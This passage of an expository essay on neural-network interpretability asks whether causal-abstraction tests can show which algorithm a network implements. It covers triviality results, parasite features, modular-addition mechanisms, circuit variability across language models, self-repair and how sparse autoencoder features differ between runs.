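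The result of such a test depends heavily on which re-descriptions and interventions are permitted. Imagine a circuit in which D₁ encodes whether the first pair is equal, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. This circuit never compares the second pair separately. But D₁ equals B₁, and "1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0" equals B₂, so a one-to-one re-description turns the circuit into the algorithm above. To set B₁ to 0, we would have to fix D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new mechanism that computes whether A₃ and A₄ differ. It seems wrong to say that this circuit carries out the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues share this intuition, but they think it concerns what makes a good explanation, not what counts as implementation.

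### Degrees of agreement

For trained networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for the hand-built network. If we wrongly aligned B₂ with h₃ alone, it would be 69% (176 of the 256 combinations of base and source), which is unimpressive because a guess at a yes-or-no answer would be right about half the time.

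Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of approximate abstraction. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* requires choosing a measure of similarity between the algorithm's results and the network's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. If the resulting number exceeds a cutoff η, the algorithm is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy uses the mean and counts similarity as 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't.

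An algorithm that fits a network less closely can sometimes explain it better. Suppose a network treats one particular unequal pair as equal and so answers wrongly. An algorithm that included this error would fit the network exactly, but judged against that algorithm, the network has made no mistake. Harding's criteria for representation require that misrepresentation be possible, and we can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's simplicity, or a tendency of the larger system to correct such errors, might justify this preference.

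### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes trivial if every one-to-one re-description of a layer is permitted. Any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, for interchange interventions, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of tokens are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
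3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations leads the rest of the network to produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

By the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that computes the same outputs as the network.

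The proof constructs the re-description layer by layer. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer, so there are enough real numbers to give each vector new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the vector. An interchange intervention then produces a combination of coordinates that usually belongs to no actual input. The re-description can map that combination back to any unused activation vector, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one from which the network will produce the algorithm's answer. The re-description in effect contains a lookup table of the right answers, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting.

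They also tested whether such re-descriptions can be learned, by training reversible neural networks to serve as flexible maps. On the "same or different" task, they reached over 80% accuracy with a small network that had random weights. Their other task used Pythia, a family of open language models. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the names recur. Accuracy was 100% with randomly initialized models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these results, because random networks do not solve the task. The results are in one way more troubling, because these networks had not learned any algorithm.

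An alignment that exists in principle can still be hard to learn. One algorithm for the "same or different" task stores the first object instead of a comparison. Its accuracy stayed near 50% on a trained network, even with the flexible map. The map could fit 1,000 training interventions almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small.

### Older triviality arguments

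Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem for theories on which a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Suppose a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃ as it warms, and a program passes through states P, Q and P. If we label r₁ and r₃ "P" and r₂ "Q", the rock has run the program according to these theories. With so few constraints on the labels, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

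David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts for the components of the computational state, and the causal relations among these parts mirror those in the computation, including in situations that don't arise. Labelling the rock's states is not enough, because the labels don't determine what the rock would have done from a different starting point.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because its contrived re-descriptions satisfy causal demands of this kind. It is also narrower, since it applies only to networks that already solve the task. Still, it gives reason to doubt that causal structure alone can distinguish the algorithm a network uses from others that would give the same answers.

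### Replies and their costs

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition because even a contrived re-description gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They doubt that anyone who wants to explain only one fixed behaviour of one network could want more. This position is consistent, but if a network implements every algorithm for its task, we learn nothing new from finding that it implements a particular one. We then need another criterion to separate good explanations from bad ones.

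The usual alternative is to permit only linear re-descriptions, such as rotations, partly because later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The results on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model also support this restriction. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, whereas accuracy with a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage and so could not be used to tell what the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to trust the linear result, and the linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own.

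Allowing only linear maps may exclude variables that a network actually uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector and its identity in the direction. No linear map can separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes concepts as often being only approximately linear, so a strict test might reject some that a looser one would accept.

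Linearity does not exclude every spurious variable either. Suppose a layer has two activations, g and n. The activation g is −1 if a sentence's subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, but the later layers do not use it. They produce a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, with n = −1. We can re-describe the layer by u = g and v = n − 2g, so that n = v + 2u. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 1. If we keep v fixed and change u to 1, its value for a sentence about a woman, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb's number, although g has no effect in the network.

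Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can produce parasite features under fairly mild conditions, and rotations under stricter ones. They also found one in a case where the algorithm was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to isolate this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Yet when the team deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. This is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. But the team could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, and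 such changes have nothing to do with carrying.

Another reply is to require that an algorithm predict behaviour in new cases. If a child solves the "same or different" task with shapes and faces by using the algorithm above, she should also solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on variants of a task. Testing generalization also distinguished the random Pythia model from the trained one. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences shared names. When the sentences did not share names, the flexible map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one.

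Under this requirement, the verdict depends on which new cases matter, and so partly on the interests of whoever wants the explanation. The requirement also doesn't rule out parasite features, since the map for carrying worked on sums the team had held back from training. Generalization is good evidence against a memorized lookup table, but researchers also need to check whether the network uses the variable when nobody is intervening.

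### Algorithms as realized properties

A claim that a network realizes an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies which re-descriptions of the network's activations are permitted, which inputs and interventions it covers, and how much error is acceptable. If every re-description is permitted and Sutter and colleagues' assumptions hold, the claim adds nothing to the statement that the network solves the task. If only rotations are permitted, the claim is substantive, because the network's weights determine whether any rotation meets the standard researchers have chosen.

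Like Woodward's test for causes, this standard does not show that a variable is irreducible, since B₂ is just the equality of two activations. A network can also meet the standard for more than one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues aligned the trained "same or different" network both with an algorithm that makes two separate comparisons and with one that stores only the comparison of the first pair. These are compatible, because leaving B₂ out of the fuller algorithm gives the simpler one. Two algorithms are rivals only if they give conflicting accounts of how the network reaches its answer, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks can meet the standard for rival algorithms.

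## Experiments on whether a capability has a single mechanism

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is one of the clearest cases of researchers recovering an algorithm from a trained network. Numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the networks' algorithm from their weights. The networks turn each number into a rotation, then combine the rotations.

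The method is easier to follow modulo 12. Each step around the circle is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and computes the cosine of the combined angle from these:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° · cos 90° − sin 300° · sin 90° = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87

This is the cosine of 30°, the angle for 1, and a similar identity gives the sine. The logit for each candidate answer c is cos(30° · (10 + 3 − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

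That is a narrow margin, so the networks repeat the calculation at several frequencies and add the results. With steps of 150° instead of 30°, the logit is again 1 for the right answer but −0.87 for 0 and 2. Adding the logits from these two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 1 each for the next-highest answers, 3 and 11.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly.

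The analysis also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got them all right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation algorithm had developed gradually before this jump, and that the jump came as training removed the memorized answers. So the network already had much of the mechanism for solving new sums before its accuracy on them improved.

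### One algorithm or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm and argued that similar networks learn a different one. The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. One of their networks, which added modulo 59, had constant attention and seemed to average the two points on the circle instead.

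On the 12-hour circle, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. So does the midpoint between 7 and 6, or between any other two numbers that add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, and the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give these logits:

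Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. If each step around the circle is 30°, the logit for the right answer is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is 0 for 10 + 4, because the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one frequency at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The logits of a network with ordinary attention depended much less on the distance between the numbers.

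In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine the number modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10. The neurons for each frequency respond to a group of neighbouring answers on that frequency's circle, and several frequencies together leave only one possible answer. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

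In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, concluding that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as an example of each algorithm. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to the first layer after attention, for the neurons of a single frequency. The points formed the same disc in both, which is the shape that results from adding the two vectors. They found a similar pattern in hundreds of networks that they trained themselves.

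*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures how little the logits depend on the distance between the numbers. Every network in the study scored between 0.976 and 0.990, whereas Zhong and colleagues had reported scores of 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. Networks might therefore share a first step and still differ in what they do with the result.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two seems to depend on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. They are different algorithms if the description includes the formula for the logits, but two implementations of the same algorithm if it includes only the fact that the network narrows down the answer at several frequencies. The more abstract description is true of both, but it cannot explain why some networks are less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. At a still finer level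 of detail, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts.

Mechanisms can also appear different because of how researchers describe them. Earlier work on networks trained to multiply had found no small set of important frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds one by relabelling each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents, which the network can do by rotation. The relabelling comes from number theory and was not fitted to the network's answers, so it avoids the objection to arbitrary re-descriptions that follows from Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

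### Counting the explanations of a toy network

Researchers studying modular addition started with one good explanation and later found a competing one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

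In one search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff to separate activations that count as 0 from those that count as 1. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. The neuron computes OR with a cutoff between 0 and 1, and AND with a cutoff between 1 and 2. An interpretation is consistent if each gate's value follows from the values of the gates that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

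In the other search, which began with algorithms, Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. A trained network can therefore meet a strict causal standard for more than one algorithm. The matches used only groups of neurons and cutoffs, so this can happen without the contrived re-descriptions in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

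The totals overstate the number of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues count a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection added as two. The intact network also may not rely on a subnetwork that can compute XOR on its own. But removing such duplicates would probably still leave more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit also left more than one.

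It is hard to tell from these networks what happens in large ones. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less of the network was unused. A language model is much larger than these networks but is also trained to do far more.

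### Circuits within and between language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, each prompt has five tokens followed by a target token and ten distractors, and then the first five tokens again. The model should predict the target. They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

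They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that starts from the whole computational graph and tests its connections one by one. It replaces the activation passing along a connection with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes.

The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections that either contained, and two from the same band shared 39%. Most of the variation was therefore unrelated to the band, and the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

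Tests of what the circuits do also provide evidence against separate mechanisms. Connections found in only one condition's circuits improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to produce nearly all the circuits' accuracy. The connections shared by all five included a disproportionate share of the previous-token heads and, in the larger models, of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described.

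A negative result like this is informative only if the method could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

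The circuits from any one model are alternative selections from the same network, with the same weights, so the 75 circuits are not 75 realizations of copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that extraction is unstable and that several different selections are sufficient, but they do not claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Their circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the analysis could have missed differences inside a component.

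In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They counted a set of hidden units as carrying this information if interchange interventions on the set succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

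They found similar differences in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. As in Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the models completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something away, and they had to name the other person. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and each of the other five needed two. At 95%, some of those five needed three.

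The findings of He and colleagues, who compared models, are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared circuits within a model. A model can have many sufficient sets of connections even if it has only one smallest sufficient set of heads, as each of the six GPT-2 models did among the candidate heads. The size of this smallest set can also differ between two models even if neither has a different mechanism for rare words.

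He and colleagues then audited seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Before each audit, they registered a claim of the form "at most k heads are sufficient" and predicted how many interventions they would need to establish it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using a procedure with at most a 5% chance of certifying a given claim if it is false. Estimating success rates from 100 prompts was much less reliable. In the GPT-2 models, it led to claims that were false by half a percentage point being accepted 38% of the time. To name capitals, one model needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed exactly three.

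This is good evidence that equally accurate models can differ in their parts, as multiple realizability requires. It is weaker evidence that they use different algorithms, because two heads in one model and three in another might carry the same information and use it in the same way. It is unclear whether such realizers are relevantly different by Polger's standard. The number of heads also depends on the threshold. In one model, the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold rose from two to three and fell back to two late in training, while accuracy barely changed.

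The audits extend the evidence well beyond toy networks, but only for narrow tasks. Each task had a one-token answer, and the interventions affected only the last token of the prompt. The audits do not show that a broad capability such as translation depends on a few heads or on any one circuit.

### Self-repair

Many of these experiments disable part of a network and measure what is lost, but language models can partly compensate for the damage. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount that when researchers disable important attention heads, backup heads increase their contribution.

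Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 if A is disabled. Disabling A then lowers the logit by only 1. If we also hold B at its normal output, as Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires, the logit falls by 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the answer depends on having A, and the drop of 3 measures how much A normally contributes. A researcher who saw only the drop of 1 might wrongly conclude that A has little to do with the task.

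Self-repair can also make the circuit that a method finds depend on the order in which the method tests connections. If either of two heads is enough for the task, the method discards whichever it tests first, because removing that head makes little difference, and then has to keep the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this kind of redundancy explains why small differences between prompts produced such different circuits.

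Backup components also complicate the question of what realizes a capability. Suppose component A produces the answer on an ordinary run, while its backup, B, does nothing. A capability is a disposition, and B is part of the reason that the model would still succeed if A failed. Whether B belongs to the mechanism depends on whether we want to explain how the model produces its answers or why it does so reliably.

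### Features from sparse autoencoders

Circuits can also have features as their nodes, and researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find them. For an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of feature values f and uses them to reconstruct h:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training reduces the reconstruction error, |h − ĥ|², while keeping most feature values at zero, often by adding a penalty proportional to their sum. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space.

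A small example shows why features split. Suppose h is (1, 0.3) for texts about dogs and (1, −0.3) for texts about cats. An autoencoder with room for one feature might use the direction (1, 0), which we could call "pet", and reconstruct both vectors with a small error. With room for two, it can represent both vectors exactly by giving dogs and cats a direction each. A "pet" feature with further features for the difference between dogs and cats could also be exact, but then two features would be active for each text and the penalty would be higher. The penalty therefore favours the split even if later layers use only the "pet" direction, because the training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do.

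Two studies from 2025 found that these choices affect which features an autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues showed that larger autoencoders find some features that smaller ones miss entirely. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders and found that many features could be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose varied only the random seed. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them.

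The model's weights and activations were the same in every run, so these differences come from the autoencoder. They are strong evidence against treating any one list as the list of the model's features. But a direction that only one run finds may still carry information that the model uses, and interventions can test whether it does. Features that appear across many seeds are less likely to be accidents of training, though a feature could also recur because every run has the same sparsity penalty. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether circuits made of these recurring features vary as much as the circuits they extracted.
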